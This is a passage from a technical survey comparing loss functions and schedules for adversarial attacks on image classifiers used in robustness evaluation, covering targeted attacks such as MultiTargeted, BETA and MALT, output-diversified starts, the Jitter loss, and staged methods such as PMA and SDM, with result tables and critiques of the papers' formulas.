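| Target logit only | 134 | 80 |
| Target logit and its closest competitor | 126 | 95 |

When all steps were the same size, CE needed the fewest iterations and the smallest total $\ell_2$ change. Sign steps became the slowest. They look fast in the first column because each one changes the image more. Each step took about as long with one loss as with another, so Ozbulak and colleagues attribute the slowness of the original Carlini-Wagner attack to its long search for a small perturbation rather than to its loss.

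They explain CE's speed by its gradient at the start, when the model is confident in the original class. The targeted CE gradient then lowers that class's logit and raises the target's, both at full strength. This is certainly better than raising the target's logit alone, but the logit margin also does both, so it can't explain the gap between 55 and 95. Their fourth update uses two adjustable weights and aims for a lead of 20 over the competitor, so it is not a plain logit margin. CE may also have an advantage in the middle of the run, when several classes compete with the target and CE lowers all of them together.

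The advantage doesn't transfer easily to robustness tests under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. PGD takes sign steps there, and CE with sign steps was the slowest combination in the equal-change experiment, although it produced much smaller $\ell_\infty$ changes than the others. All of these attacks eventually succeed on an undefended network, so the experiment measures speed and doesn't show which images an attack would miss. Ozbulak and colleagues also report that CE's gradient disappears once the model is confident in the target class, so CE can't push an adversarial example much further, whereas a loss on logits can.

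CE is more clearly useful against defences with random components. Such a model may classify the same image differently from one run to the next, so an input that only just crosses the decision boundary will often be classified correctly the next time. Croce and Hein tested nine such settings, and CE gave a lower robust accuracy than DLR in all of them, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. In six, they judged that the random component had little influence and attacked the models without averaging gradients. In the other three, where they averaged 20 gradients at each step, CE's lead was 0.6 to 2.8 points. They point out that maximising CE minimises the model's confidence in the true class, which helps when a single misclassification is not enough. DLR's flat region may also contribute, since the gradient vanishes once the true class drops to third place. AutoAttack therefore includes one APGD run on plain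 CE alongside its margin-based attacks.

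## Attacking each wrong class in turn

To stop an attack from following only the leading rival, a tester can run a separate attack for each wrong class $t$, which maximises

$$m_t = z_t - z_y$$

and ignores the other classes. After the last run, the tester keeps the perturbation with the highest margin. In the two-input model with rivals A and B, the run for A ends at a correct prediction, but the run for B raises $\eta_2$ from any starting point and succeeds.

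Gowal and colleagues named this attack MultiTargeted. It is PGD with restarts, except that each restart targets the next wrong class, so it needs no more computation than the same number of restarts on one loss. The attack still succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, even one that was not the target.

### When separate runs beat random restarts

Gowal and colleagues explain the advantage with a linear three-class model whose input is a single number. Within the permitted range, raising the input brings the first wrong class's logit closer to the true class's but never above it, while lowering the input eventually puts the second wrong class's logit above the true class's. The logit margin therefore peaks at both ends of the range, but only the lower end is adversarial.

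A random start has a 50% chance of leading to the lower end, so two random restarts succeed with probability $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$. MultiTargeted uses one restart for each wrong class. The difference $z_2 - z_0$ is a straight line, so following its gradient leads to the lower end from any starting point, and the attack always succeeds. In a more extreme version of the example, two random restarts succeed only 25% of the time, so a single run succeeds about 13% of the time, and a tester would need 21 random restarts for a 95% chance of success.

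They then repeated the experiment a million times with random weights and biases. Where an adversarial example existed, two random restarts on the ordinary loss found one 96.16% of the time. The restarts always succeeded when both wrong classes were within reach, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. With more classes, random restarts also did worse when fewer of the wrong classes were within reach. A good classifier typically has few wrong classes within reach.

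Their theorem covers linear models in general. It has three conditions:

- the logits are linear functions of the input throughout the permitted region;
- the region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points;
- the attack has at least one restart for each wrong class.

MultiTargeted then always finds the highest margin if each run is long enough to converge, because each $m_t$ is linear and gradient ascent on a linear function over a convex region can't get stuck at a lower peak. The logit margin and CE are convex functions of the input in such a model, so they can have separate peaks at different corners of the region.

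Deep networks are not linear, so the proof does not apply to them. Gowal and colleagues expected the attack to work best on networks that are nearly linear within the budget. They measured how much the logits' gradients vary there and found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models are close to linear, while the MNIST model by Mądry and colleagues is not.

The results fit this expectation. With 180,000 steps per image on the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, MultiTargeted lowered robust accuracy to 44.05%, while the best version of ordinary PGD lowered it to 44.51%. On the MNIST model, with 1.8 million steps per image, ordinary PGD was stronger, lowering robust accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted.

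### A guarantee for any classifier

Robey and colleagues prove a result that does not require linearity. Their Proposition 1 concerns the wrong class and the perturbation that together give the highest logit difference within the budget:

$$(j^*, \eta^*) \in \arg\max_{j \neq y,\; \lVert \eta \rVert \leq \varepsilon} \; z_j(x+\eta) - z_y(x+\eta)$$

If this highest difference is positive, $x + \eta^*$ is an adversarial example. Otherwise, no adversarial example exists for that image. The proof uses only the sign of the logit difference.

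Robey and colleagues point out that the theorem by Gowal and colleagues holds only for linear functions, whereas theirs holds for any classifier. The two results establish different things, however. The earlier theorem guarantees that gradient ascent reaches the maximum, while Proposition 1 assumes that the attack has already found it. Nor does the proposition favour separate runs over a single one, because the order of the two maximisations makes no difference:

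$$\max_{j \neq y} \, \max_{\lVert \eta \rVert \leq \varepsilon} m_j \;=\; \max_{\lVert \eta \rVert \leq \varepsilon} \, \max_{j \neq y} m_j$$

The right-hand side is the highest logit margin, so a perfect search using the ordinary margin loss has the same guarantee. Attacking each wrong class separately can therefore help only by making the search easier.

BETA (best targeted attack) keeps one perturbation for each wrong class. At every step, it updates each perturbation with a standard optimiser to raise that class's logit difference, then projects it back into the budget. At the end, it returns the perturbation with the largest difference.

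Robey and colleagues tested BETA on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models, with 30 steps per class and no restarts. The models' robust accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 points higher under BETA than under AutoAttack, a difference of at most 17 of the 10,000 test images, but BETA ran about five times as fast. Targeted APGD with the same 30 steps matched BETA on one model and lowered accuracy by a further 0.01 to 0.13 points on the other eight. The results therefore support targeting every wrong class, but not BETA's particular optimiser or loss.

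### The targeted DLR loss

Targeted APGD maximises a version of the DLR loss that Croce and Hein adapted to a chosen class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4}\right)}$$

The denominator uses the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits. If it used only the third, the loss would be −1 whenever the true class ranked first and the target third, so its gradient would be zero.

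Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with five random restarts on the untargeted DLR loss. The targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The largest difference was 12.48 points, and the difference for the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues was 1.75 points. Some of this advantage may come from the larger number of runs. On MNIST, the targeted runs did worse on six of nine models, in line with the MNIST result for MultiTargeted.

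When the target is far behind, the targeted DLR loss can increase as the true class's logit rises. Suppose the five highest logits are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0, the true class is first and the target is fifth. The loss is $-5/2.5 = -2$. If the true class's logit rises to 6, the loss increases to $-6/3.5 \approx -1.71$, although the target has fallen further behind. This happens for any target ranked below fourth whose logit is lower than the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits, which appears in the denominator. While the true class leads, the gradient pushes up the logits of both the true class and the target, and pushes down the third- and fourth-highest logits.

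This probably helps explain a result by Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 20 PGD steps per class, using the plain logit difference and six rescaled versions of it. The plain difference left 5,219 of the 10,000 test images misclassified, including those misclassified before the attack, while targeted DLR, one of the rescaled versions, left 5,078. The plain difference succeeded on 143 images where targeted DLR failed, and the reverse happened on two.

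### The cost, and which classes to try

The number of runs grows with the number of classes. The table gives the total gradient steps for an image that survives every run, at 100 steps per run, as in AutoAttack, and at 30, as in BETA.

| Classes | Runs | Steps at 100 per run | Steps at 30 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 900 | 270 |
| 100 | 99 | 9,900 | 2,970 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 99,900 | 29,970 |

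A tester can stop attacking an image at the first success, so only the images that survive need every attack, but on a robust model these may be half of the test set or more. Croce and Hein therefore attack only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, which takes at most 900 steps per image for any number of classes. Gowal and colleagues found that attacking just the top two classes, with the same total number of steps, beat ordinary PGD on all three of their ImageNet models and on three of four CIFAR-10 models.

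Gao and colleagues' minimum-margin attack also ranks the wrong classes by their probability on the original image. It attacks them in that order, using the plain logit difference and APGD's step-size rule, and stops at the first success. Attacking only the top three classes achieved 99.13% of the success rate of attacking every wrong class on CIFAR-10, in about a third of the time, and 99.49% on CIFAR-100, in 3% of the time. The difference is still noticeable on the scale of these comparisons, since robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.69% with three targets and 46.21% with all nine.

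The next table gives their robust accuracies (%) and running times (seconds) for two adversarially trained networks. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on CE, 20 steps | 51.14 (60 s) | 57.68 (166 s) |
| Minimum-margin, 3 targets, 20 steps | 46.69 (126 s) | 49.15 (332 s) |
| Minimum-margin, 9 targets, 100 steps | 46.11 (1,421 s) | 47.29 (4,431 s) |
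| AutoAttack, untargeted DLR and FAB | 46.43 (3,885 s) | 48.44 (11,146 s) |
| AutoAttack, targeted DLR and FAB | 46.12 (5,970 s) | 47.36 (25,116 s) |

Gao and colleagues report that their attack performs comparably to AutoAttack with 3% of the computation. They compared their three-target version with an AutoAttack that uses untargeted DLR and FAB, whereas Croce and Hein chose the targeted versions of both. Against the targeted ensemble, the three-target version falls short by 0.57 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.79 on SVHN. A version with nine targets and 100 steps matches the targeted ensemble in a quarter of the time or less.

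A high logit on the original image does not guarantee that a class is easy to reach. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) shows two ImageNet images on which AutoAttack fails but a targeted attack succeeds. The successful target classes had the 18th- and 52nd-highest logits, so a list of the nine highest-logit wrong classes left them out.

Their method, MALT, divides each class's logit gap by the rate at which a perturbation can close it:

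$$\frac{z_y - z_t}{\lVert \nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_y \rVert}$$

In a linear model, this ratio is the length of the shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation that makes the two classes tie. In the model with rivals A and B, A trails by 1 and can gain 0.8 per unit of change, so it needs a change of 1.25, which exceeds the budget of 1. B trails by 1.5 but can gain 2 per unit, so it needs only 0.75. Ranking by logits puts A first, while MALT puts B first.

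MALT computes this ratio for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and runs targeted APGD on the best nine. The ranking takes 100 backward passes, and the attack itself takes 1,800 forward and backward passes. Melamed and colleagues count 9,727 passes for AutoAttack. In their experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and on several more. The ranking depends on gradients at the original image, so it could miss a class whose gradient changes greatly within the budget.

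### Starting points that favour different classes

Random restarts could replace separate targets if the highest-scoring wrong class varied from one starting point to the next. *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, by Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), shows that this hardly happens with ordinary random starts. On a robust CIFAR-10 model, the logits at such starting points were only 0.38 apart on average.

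Their alternative, output-diversified initialisation (ODI), draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class, takes two gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits, and starts the attack from there. Each restart uses new weights and so favours different classes. With ODI, the average distance between the logits rose to 6.41. In the model with A and B, if the two steps reach the edge of the budget, ODI finds an adversarial input whenever B's weight is positive, which is half the time. Attacks on the logit margin from uniformly random starts succeed 37.5% of the time.

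Tashiro and colleagues gave PGD 20 restarts of 20 steps each and counted the two ODI steps toward each restart's 20. ODI lowered robust accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on a CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, from 43.5% to 42.3% on an ImageNet model, and by only 0.1 points on MNIST. With 20 restarts of 150 steps, it reached 44.00% on the CIFAR-10 model, compared with 44.05% for MultiTargeted, which used 60 times as many steps. That ratio exaggerates ODI's advantage, because Gowal and colleagues found that extra steps and restarts eventually add little to MultiTargeted, so it may get close to its final result with far fewer steps.

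### Noise on the outputs

Schwinn and colleagues noticed that untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 models mostly lead to a few wrong classes. Cats become dogs and cars become trucks, for example. Their Jitter loss adds random noise at each step so that the attack tries other classes too. Until the attack succeeds, the loss is

$$\left\lVert \, \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\alpha z}{\max_i |z_i|}\right) + n - Y \, \right\rVert_2$$

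where $Y$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, $n$ is Gaussian noise, and $\alpha = 10$ sets the scale of the logits. Without noise, the loss gives each wrong class's probability a weight equal to that probability. The noise changes these weights at random, so a minor rival sometimes gets a much larger push. Adding noise to the wrong classes' outputs would do nothing for CE, which depends only on the true class's probability.

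With 100 steps of APGD, Jitter gave a lower robust accuracy than CE, DLR and the logit margin on all 19 models. Its lead over the best of the three was usually between 0.3 and 1.3 points, and at most 13.8. For the model with the largest lead, Schwinn and colleagues added Jitter's parts one at a time. Rescaling the logits lowered robust accuracy from 52.34% to 18.29%, then replacing CE with the Euclidean distance lowered it to 18.13%, and finally adding noise lowered it to 7.54%. They tuned the noise level for each model on 100 images, an advantage the other losses did not have.

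Jitter does not fully replace targeted runs. Schwinn and colleagues also ran it with five restarts of 200 steps, or 1,000 steps in total. Seven of the models they tested appear in Croce and Hein's results for a budget of 8/255. On all seven, targeted APGD used 900 steps and gave a robust accuracy 0.16 to 1.88 points lower than Jitter did.

### Can one untargeted run match many targeted ones?

*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) presents two changes to untargeted APGD that nearly close the gap. Variant A computes the initial gradient from CE and then switches to DLR. In the paper's description of the algorithm, CE determines only the direction of the first update, which is large because APGD starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$.

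Variant A+ adds a few steps that push the image away from the class with the tenth-highest logit, by maximising the negative of its targeted DLR loss. These steps stop once the choice of class becomes stable across the batch. The side effect of targeted DLR may explain why this helps. For a target this far behind, maximising the loss normally raises the true class's logit and lowers the third and fourth highest. Reversing the loss's sign does the opposite, so one of those two classes could become the highest-scoring wrong class before ordinary DLR begins.

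The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for four of the 12 models, all with a budget of 8/255. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Dataset | CE | DLR | Variant A | Variant A+ | Targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28 | 68.23 | 67.67 | 67.44 | 67.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06 | 39.59 | 39.00 | 38.94 | 38.81 |
| SVHN | 68.27 | 66.21 | 65.11 | 64.72 | 64.02 |
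| Tiny ImageNet | 37.43 | 32.52 | 31.44 | 31.40 | 31.28 |

Across all 12 models, Al-Najjar and Jelasity found that untargeted DLR left robust accuracy 0.23 to 2.19 points higher than targeted APGD did. Variant A+ reduced this gap to between 0.01 and 0.70 points, with the largest gap on SVHN. On eight models they used a single untargeted run, which was five to eight times as fast as targeted APGD. On the other four they gave the untargeted attack five restarts, and it saved less than half the time.

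## Changing the objective during an attack

Al-Najjar and Jelasity's variant A switches from CE to DLR after one step. Other attacks divide a run into longer stages and use a different loss in each, so that a later loss can make up for the weakness of an earlier one.

Two small models from earlier sections show how changing the objective can help. In the linear three-class model from Robey and colleagues, CE raises both rivals equally and stops at a correct prediction. In the model with rivals A and B, an attack on the logit margin targets A, which starts closer but can never overtake the true class. Starting with CE and then switching to the logit margin succeeds on both models. In the linear model, the CE stage ends with the two rivals tied, and the margin stage then has to favour one of them, which leads to the wrong prediction on the diagonal. In the model with A and B, the CE stage raises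 both rivals, so B is already in the lead when the margin stage begins.

Cross-entropy (CE) suits the start of a run because it lowers the true class's probability without targeting a particular wrong class. The attack can then switch to a margin loss, which is better for the end of the run because it focuses on the wrong class with the highest score. The order matters if the attack returns its last iterate. In the linear model, for example, using CE second would move the misclassified input back to where the model classifies it correctly.

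### Alternating between standard losses

Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, tested the simplest version of this idea. They divide a run of $T$ steps into $K$ equal stages and use the loss $L_k$ in stage $k$:

$$L = L_k \quad \text{for} \quad \frac{(k-1)T}{K} \leq t < \frac{kT}{K}$$

Each stage starts where the previous one ended, so a run with two losses takes as much compute as a run of the same length with one loss.

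They illustrate the idea with a linear model that has two input values and the logits

$$z = (0.3x_1 - 0.3x_2,\;\; x_1 - 0.01x_2,\;\; -0.25x_1 + 0.75x_2)$$

The input is $(-0.45, -0.8)$, the first class is the true one, and the $\ell_2$ budget is 0.4. In the paper's plot, PGD succeeds with CE and gets stuck with the logit margin. The printed numbers can't produce this result, because the nearest decision boundary is 0.50 from the input, so there is no adversarial example within the budget. With a budget of 0.6, the model behaves as described. The second class starts with a slightly higher logit than the third, so PGD with the logit margin moves towards the second class, which would take a change of 0.72, more than the budget allows. With CE, PGD moves towards both classes and reaches the third at its second step.

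Their main experiment covers 25 published robust models. Every attack took 100 steps of size $\varepsilon/4$, starting from the original image, with no restarts. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for four of the models, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Model | CE | Logit margin | DLR | CE, then logit margin | CE, then DLR | Logit margin, then DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
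| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 52.24 | 52.59 | 53.55 | 50.29 | 50.22 | 52.63 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 56.00 | 51.88 | 51.97 | 51.45 | 51.43 | 51.86 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 33.17 | 30.84 | 32.34 | 29.43 | 29.43 | 30.83 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 38.78 | 37.62 | 38.04 | 35.30 | 35.26 | 37.64 |

On all 25 models, changing from CE to either margin loss gave a lower robust accuracy than any single loss. Changing from the logit margin to DLR, which is a similar loss, gave results within 0.06 points of the logit margin alone. The benefit therefore comes from combining CE with a margin loss. Using all three losses in turn gave results within 0.07 points of CE followed by DLR. Antoniou and colleagues suggest that a third stage leaves each loss too few steps to reach its plateau.

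Using both losses helps more when they do about equally well separately. On the six CIFAR-10 models where CE and the logit margin are within 0.8 points of each other, using both lowers robust accuracy by 1.06 to 2.06 points compared with the better loss alone. On the four where CE is more than 2 points worse, the gain is only 0.43 to 0.74 points. This is likely because two losses with similar totals still fail on different images, so a run that uses both can succeed on many of the images that each one misses.

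On all 15 CIFAR-10 models, the three-stage attack also gave a lower robust accuracy than APGD on CE, APGD on DLR or FAB, by an average of 0.42 points compared with the best of the three. This doesn't show that it beats AutoAttack, because Antoniou and colleagues ran DLR and FAB as untargeted attacks with 100 steps, whereas AutoAttack runs both against nine target classes.

### Imbalanced gradients and margin decomposition

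Ma, Jiang and colleagues, in *Imbalanced Gradients* (2023), proposed another reason to change the loss. The gradient of the logit margin has two terms:

$$\nabla_x m = \nabla_x z_r - \nabla_x z_y$$

If one term is much larger than the other, it determines the sign of almost every gradient entry, and the smaller term has little effect on the attack. In Antoniou and colleagues' summary of the argument, the larger term can then lead the attack to a poor solution, and the problem can also affect CE and DLR.

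A larger term isn't harmful in itself, since the combined gradient still gives the best direction for a very small step. The harm comes when the large term soon flattens out. Suppose a model has two classes and a single input value, which an attack may change by $\eta$ between −1 and 1:

$$z_y = 0.3\tanh(10\eta), \qquad z_r = -0.5 + \eta$$

At the original input, the true class's logit changes three times as fast as the rival's, so the margin rises as $\eta$ falls. PGD with small steps therefore lowers $\eta$ and stops at about $\eta = -0.11$, where the margin is −0.37 and the prediction is still correct. But at $\eta = 1$, the margin is +0.2 and the prediction is wrong. The true class's logit changes quickly near the start but by at most 0.3 in either direction, while the rival's logit keeps rising across the whole range.

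With two classes, cross-entropy always increases with the margin, so an attack that maximizes it gets stuck at the same point. The ranking problem behind high-loss non-adversarial examples requires at least three classes, so this example shows the effect of imbalance alone.

Margin decomposition, the attack by Ma and colleagues, maximises one term of the margin alone in the first stage and the full margin in the second. Each restart switches the term used in the first stage, because an attacker can't know in advance which one will help. In the example, maximising $z_r$ first moves the input directly to $\eta = 1$, and the attack succeeds. Maximising $-z_y$ first moves it to $\eta = -1$, and the second stage then returns it to the same poor peak at −0.11. The step size falls from $2\varepsilon$ to 0 along a cosine curve.

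### A term that fades out

GAMA-PGD, by Sriramanan and colleagues, changes the objective gradually. It adds a second term to a margin loss:

$$L = \text{margin} + \lambda_t \,\lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $f$ is the model's vector of outputs, and the weight $\lambda_t$ falls to zero during the run. The extra term rewards any large change in the outputs, whichever class gains, so it helps move the attack away from the original image early in the run. The term's gradient is zero at the original image, where the squared distance is at its minimum, so a run must start at a random point or first take a step along the margin's gradient before the term has any effect.

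Antoniou and colleagues compared GAMA-PGD and margin decomposition with their three-stage attack on the 15 CIFAR-10 models, again with 100 steps and no restarts. They also ran the three-stage attack with the step-size schedule of each of the other two attacks. The averages below are taken over their results for the individual models.

| Attack | Average robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| CE, fixed steps | 58.47 |
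| DLR, fixed steps | 57.40 |
| Logit margin, fixed steps | 56.95 |
| Three stages, fixed steps | 55.76 |
| GAMA-PGD | 55.76 |
| Margin decomposition | 55.73 |
| Three stages, GAMA-PGD's step sizes | 55.63 |
| Three stages, margin decomposition's step sizes | 55.61 |

All the attacks that change their objective beat the single-loss attacks by more than a point on average, and they differ from one another by less than 0.2. The three-stage attack achieves most of its gain with fixed steps, so the benefit can't come only from a better step-size schedule. When GAMA-PGD and the three-stage attack use the same step sizes, they differ most on GAIRAT, the model whose robustness CE greatly overstates. GAMA-PGD leaves it at 60.72% and the three-stage attack at 59.62%.

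### The PMA schedule

The probability margin attack (PMA) by Xie and colleagues copies the structure of margin decomposition but uses probabilities. For restart number $r$, counted from 1, the loss is

$$L = \begin{cases} -p_y & \text{in stage 1, if } r \text{ is odd} \\ p_r & \text{in stage 1, if } r \text{ is even} \\ p_r - p_y & \text{in stage 2} \end{cases}$$

where $p_r$ is still the top rival's probability, so its subscript does not stand for the restart. The step size falls from $2\varepsilon$ to 0 during stage 1, returns to $2\varepsilon$ at the switch and falls to 0 again. The jump at the switch lets stage 2 leave the peak that stage 1 found.

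In the main experiments, PMA has a single run of 100 steps, and stage 1 takes the first 25. Under the paper's numbering of restarts, this run begins with $-p_y$, which gives the same sign steps as CE. PMA as tested is therefore 25 steps of CE followed by 75 steps of the probability margin, much like the two-stage attacks of Antoniou and colleagues. The stage that raises only the rival's probability is never used, unless the code numbers restarts from 0.

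The next table gives robust accuracy in per cent for five of the 29 models. Every method except AutoAttack uses 100 steps. "Alternation" is the method of Antoniou and colleagues, and MIFPE is the rescaled CE loss from Yu and Xu.

| Model | PGD, probability margin | Alternation | MIFPE | Margin decomposition | PMA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 71.34 | 70.87 | 70.82 | 70.74 | 70.67 | 70.70 |
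| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 43.66 | 43.00 | 43.03 | 42.86 | 42.83 | 42.68 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 57.97 | 57.50 | 57.58 | 57.42 | 57.35 | 57.26 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 57.24 | 56.63 | 56.69 | 56.64 | 56.53 | 56.42 |
| ImageNet, mixed classifier | 59.20 | 59.29 | 62.53 | 58.69 | 58.65 | 58.31 |

PMA gave the lowest robust accuracy of all the individual attacks on every model. Robust accuracy was 0.01 to 0.55 points lower under PMA than under margin decomposition, which has the same stages but uses logits, and 0.52 to 1.06 points lower than under ordinary PGD on the probability margin. Even with its adaptive steps, APGD on the probability margin left robust accuracy 0.42 to 0.79 points higher than PMA did.

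Alternation uses only older losses, but it also beat PGD with the probability margin on 28 of the 29 models. So for most of these models, adding a CE stage helps more than replacing the logit margin with the probability margin.

PMA is nearly as strong as AutoAttack and takes about 3% of the time. Robust accuracy under PMA is at most 0.37 points higher than under AutoAttack, and on two CIFAR-10 models it is 0.03 points lower. Xie and colleagues count three such models, but on the third the two attacks tie at 71.10%.

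The length of stage 1 has little effect within a moderate range. On six models, using 15, 20 or 30 steps instead of 25 changed robust accuracy by at most 0.07 points. Splitting the 100 steps of one two-stage run among several restarts made the attack weaker, even though the restarts would use both halves of the decomposition. Robust accuracy rose by up to 0.08 points with two restarts and by 0.23 to 0.46 points with five.

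### How SDM divides a run

Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), which Liu and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, uses more stages than PMA and repeats the whole sequence. A run has $C$ cycles, each with $N$ stages that use different losses. Each stage has $T$ steps, for a total of $C \times N \times T$.

| Total steps | Cycles | Stages per cycle | Steps per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
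| 20 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 50 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 200 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 500 | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 40 |

The run starts at the original image, with no random noise, and takes gradient-sign steps of a fixed size. Each new cycle continues from where the last one ended instead of restarting. It switches the objective back to cross-entropy after the margin stages, which gives the attack another chance to leave a poor local maximum.

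Stage 1 maximises $-P_y$, where $P_y$ is the probability of the true class, so it takes the same sign steps as PGD on CE. Liu and colleagues argue that lowering this probability first narrows the set of solutions the later stages have to search.

From stage 2 onwards, SDM uses the directional probability difference ratio (DPDR). Let $P_\tau$ be the top rival's probability and $\grave{P}_n$ the $n$-th largest probability among all classes, including the true one. In stage $n$ the loss is

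$$L^{(n)} = \frac{P_\tau - P_y}{\phi - \mathrm{sign}(P_\tau - P_y)\,(P_\tau - \grave{P}_n - \phi) + \zeta}, \qquad \phi = \tfrac{1}{2}\max(P_\tau - \grave{P}_n)$$

The constant $\zeta = 10^{-10}$ prevents division by zero. The formula looks complicated because the denominator changes once the attack succeeds.

### What the loss does while the attack is failing

As long as the true class leads, $P_\tau - P_y$ is negative and its sign is −1. The denominator is then

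$$\phi + (P_\tau - \grave{P}_n - \phi) + \zeta = P_\tau - \grave{P}_n + \zeta$$

so $\phi$ cancels. The 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues gives this result. The text of the 2026 paper instead prints a denominator of $P_\tau - \grave{P}_n - \phi$, which contradicts its own formula.

In stage 2, $\grave{P}_2$ is the second-largest probability. The true class has the largest, so $\grave{P}_2$ is the top rival's own probability and the difference $P_\tau - \grave{P}_2$ is zero. Only $\zeta$ remains in the denominator:

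$$L^{(2)} = 10^{10}\,(P_\tau - P_y)$$

This is the probability margin multiplied by a constant. The constant doesn't affect sign steps, so in exact arithmetic stage 2 is PGD on the probability margin.

From stage 3 onwards, $\zeta$ is normally negligible. Writing $\rho = (P_y - P_\tau)/(P_\tau - \grave{P}_n)$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L^{(n)} = \frac{1}{P_\tau - \grave{P}_n}\left((1+\rho)\,\nabla_x P_\tau - \nabla_x P_y - \rho\,\nabla_x \grave{P}_n\right)$$

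The attack raises the top rival's probability and lowers the probabilities of the true class and the $n$-th class. DPDR resembles DLR in involving three classes, but their denominators differ. DLR measures the distance to the third class from the highest logit, which belongs to the true class until the attack succeeds, whereas DPDR measures it from the top rival.

DPDR also ignores all the other classes in these stages. Each probability is $e^{z_i}$ divided by the same sum, and this sum cancels in the ratio:

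$$L^{(n)} \approx \frac{e^{z_\tau} - e^{z_y}}{e^{z_\tau} - e^{z_n}}$$

The next table applies the five stages to the failed CIFAR-10 input that both papers use to introduce the problem. It gives the derivative of each loss with respect to the logits, scaled so that the positive derivatives add up to 1. Class 6 is the top rival.

| Stage | True class | Class 6 | Class ranked $n$-th | All other classes |
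|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | +0.29 | – | +0.71 |
| 2 | −1.00 | +0.82 | same as class 6 | +0.18 |
| 3 | −0.76 | +1.00 | −0.24 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.78 | +1.00 | −0.22 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.80 | +1.00 | −0.20 | 0 |

For the same input, DLR's derivative is −0.64 for the true class and −0.36 for the third-ranked class. The later stages are therefore close to DLR but put more of the downward push on the true class. They differ from one another mainly in which minor rival class they push down.

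Liu and colleagues say this push raises the top rival's probability. It does, but it also raises the true class's probability by the same factor. In the failed input, removing the third-ranked class would raise class 6 from 20.2% to 22.4% and the true class from 30.3% to 33.5%, so the gap would grow. Any benefit must therefore come from how the push changes the search. Every change to the pixels affects all the logits, so pushing down different minor rivals in turn may lead the attack along paths that a single margin loss would not take.

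### Which stages produce the gain

Liu and colleagues ran a test to choose SDM's settings that gives some evidence about the stages. They used ten steps, either five in each of stages 1 and 2 or two in each of the five stages. The table compares the success rates, in per cent, on models trained with MART with those of much longer runs of PGD and Carlini-Wagner.

| Model | PGD, 500 steps | SDM, stages 1–2, 10 steps | SDM, stages 1–5, 10 steps | Carlini-Wagner, 500 steps |
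|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 48.47 | 48.22 | 52.78 | 53.70 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 51.50 | 51.39 | 56.62 | 57.70 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 72.53 | 72.58 | 76.78 | 77.11 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 73.37 | 73.34 | 77.25 | 77.76 |

With only the first two stages, SDM does almost exactly as well as PGD on CE. Adding stages 3 to 5 produces the large gain. The two-stage result is surprising if stage 2 follows the probability margin, since margin losses do much better than CE on these models.

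Rounding could explain it. When the attack trails by ten percentage points, the numerator of $L^{(2)}$ contributes $10^{10}$ to the derivative with respect to $P_\tau$, and the denominator contributes about $10^{19}$. An equal and opposite contribution from $\grave{P}_2$ should cancel the larger term. But single-precision numbers near $10^{19}$ are about $10^{12}$ apart, so adding $10^{10}$ to $10^{19}$ changes nothing. After the cancellation, no gradient term would remain to raise the rival's probability, and stage 2 would repeat the CE steps of stage 1. Whether this happens depends on how the code computes the loss. A simpler possibility is that five steps of 2/255 are too few to undo the changes made in the CE stage. Recording the gradient in stage 2 would settle the question, and replacing $L^{(2)}$ with the plain probability margin would remove the risk of this rounding error.

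### After the attack succeeds

Once a rival leads, the sign becomes +1 and the denominator is

$$2\phi - (P_\tau - \grave{P}_n) + \zeta = \max(P_\tau - \grave{P}_n) - (P_\tau - \grave{P}_n) + \zeta$$

Raising the loss still raises the top rival and lowers the $n$-th class, as Liu and colleagues intend, but neither paper defines what the maximum is taken over. If it covers a single image, the two differences are equal and the denominator is always $\zeta$. If it covers a batch of images, the denominator is positive for most of them, but the gradient for one image depends on which others are in the batch. The ambiguity doesn't affect the search for a first wrong prediction, because $\phi$ cancels until then. It could affect whether an image stays misclassified until the last step, whose result the published algorithm returns.

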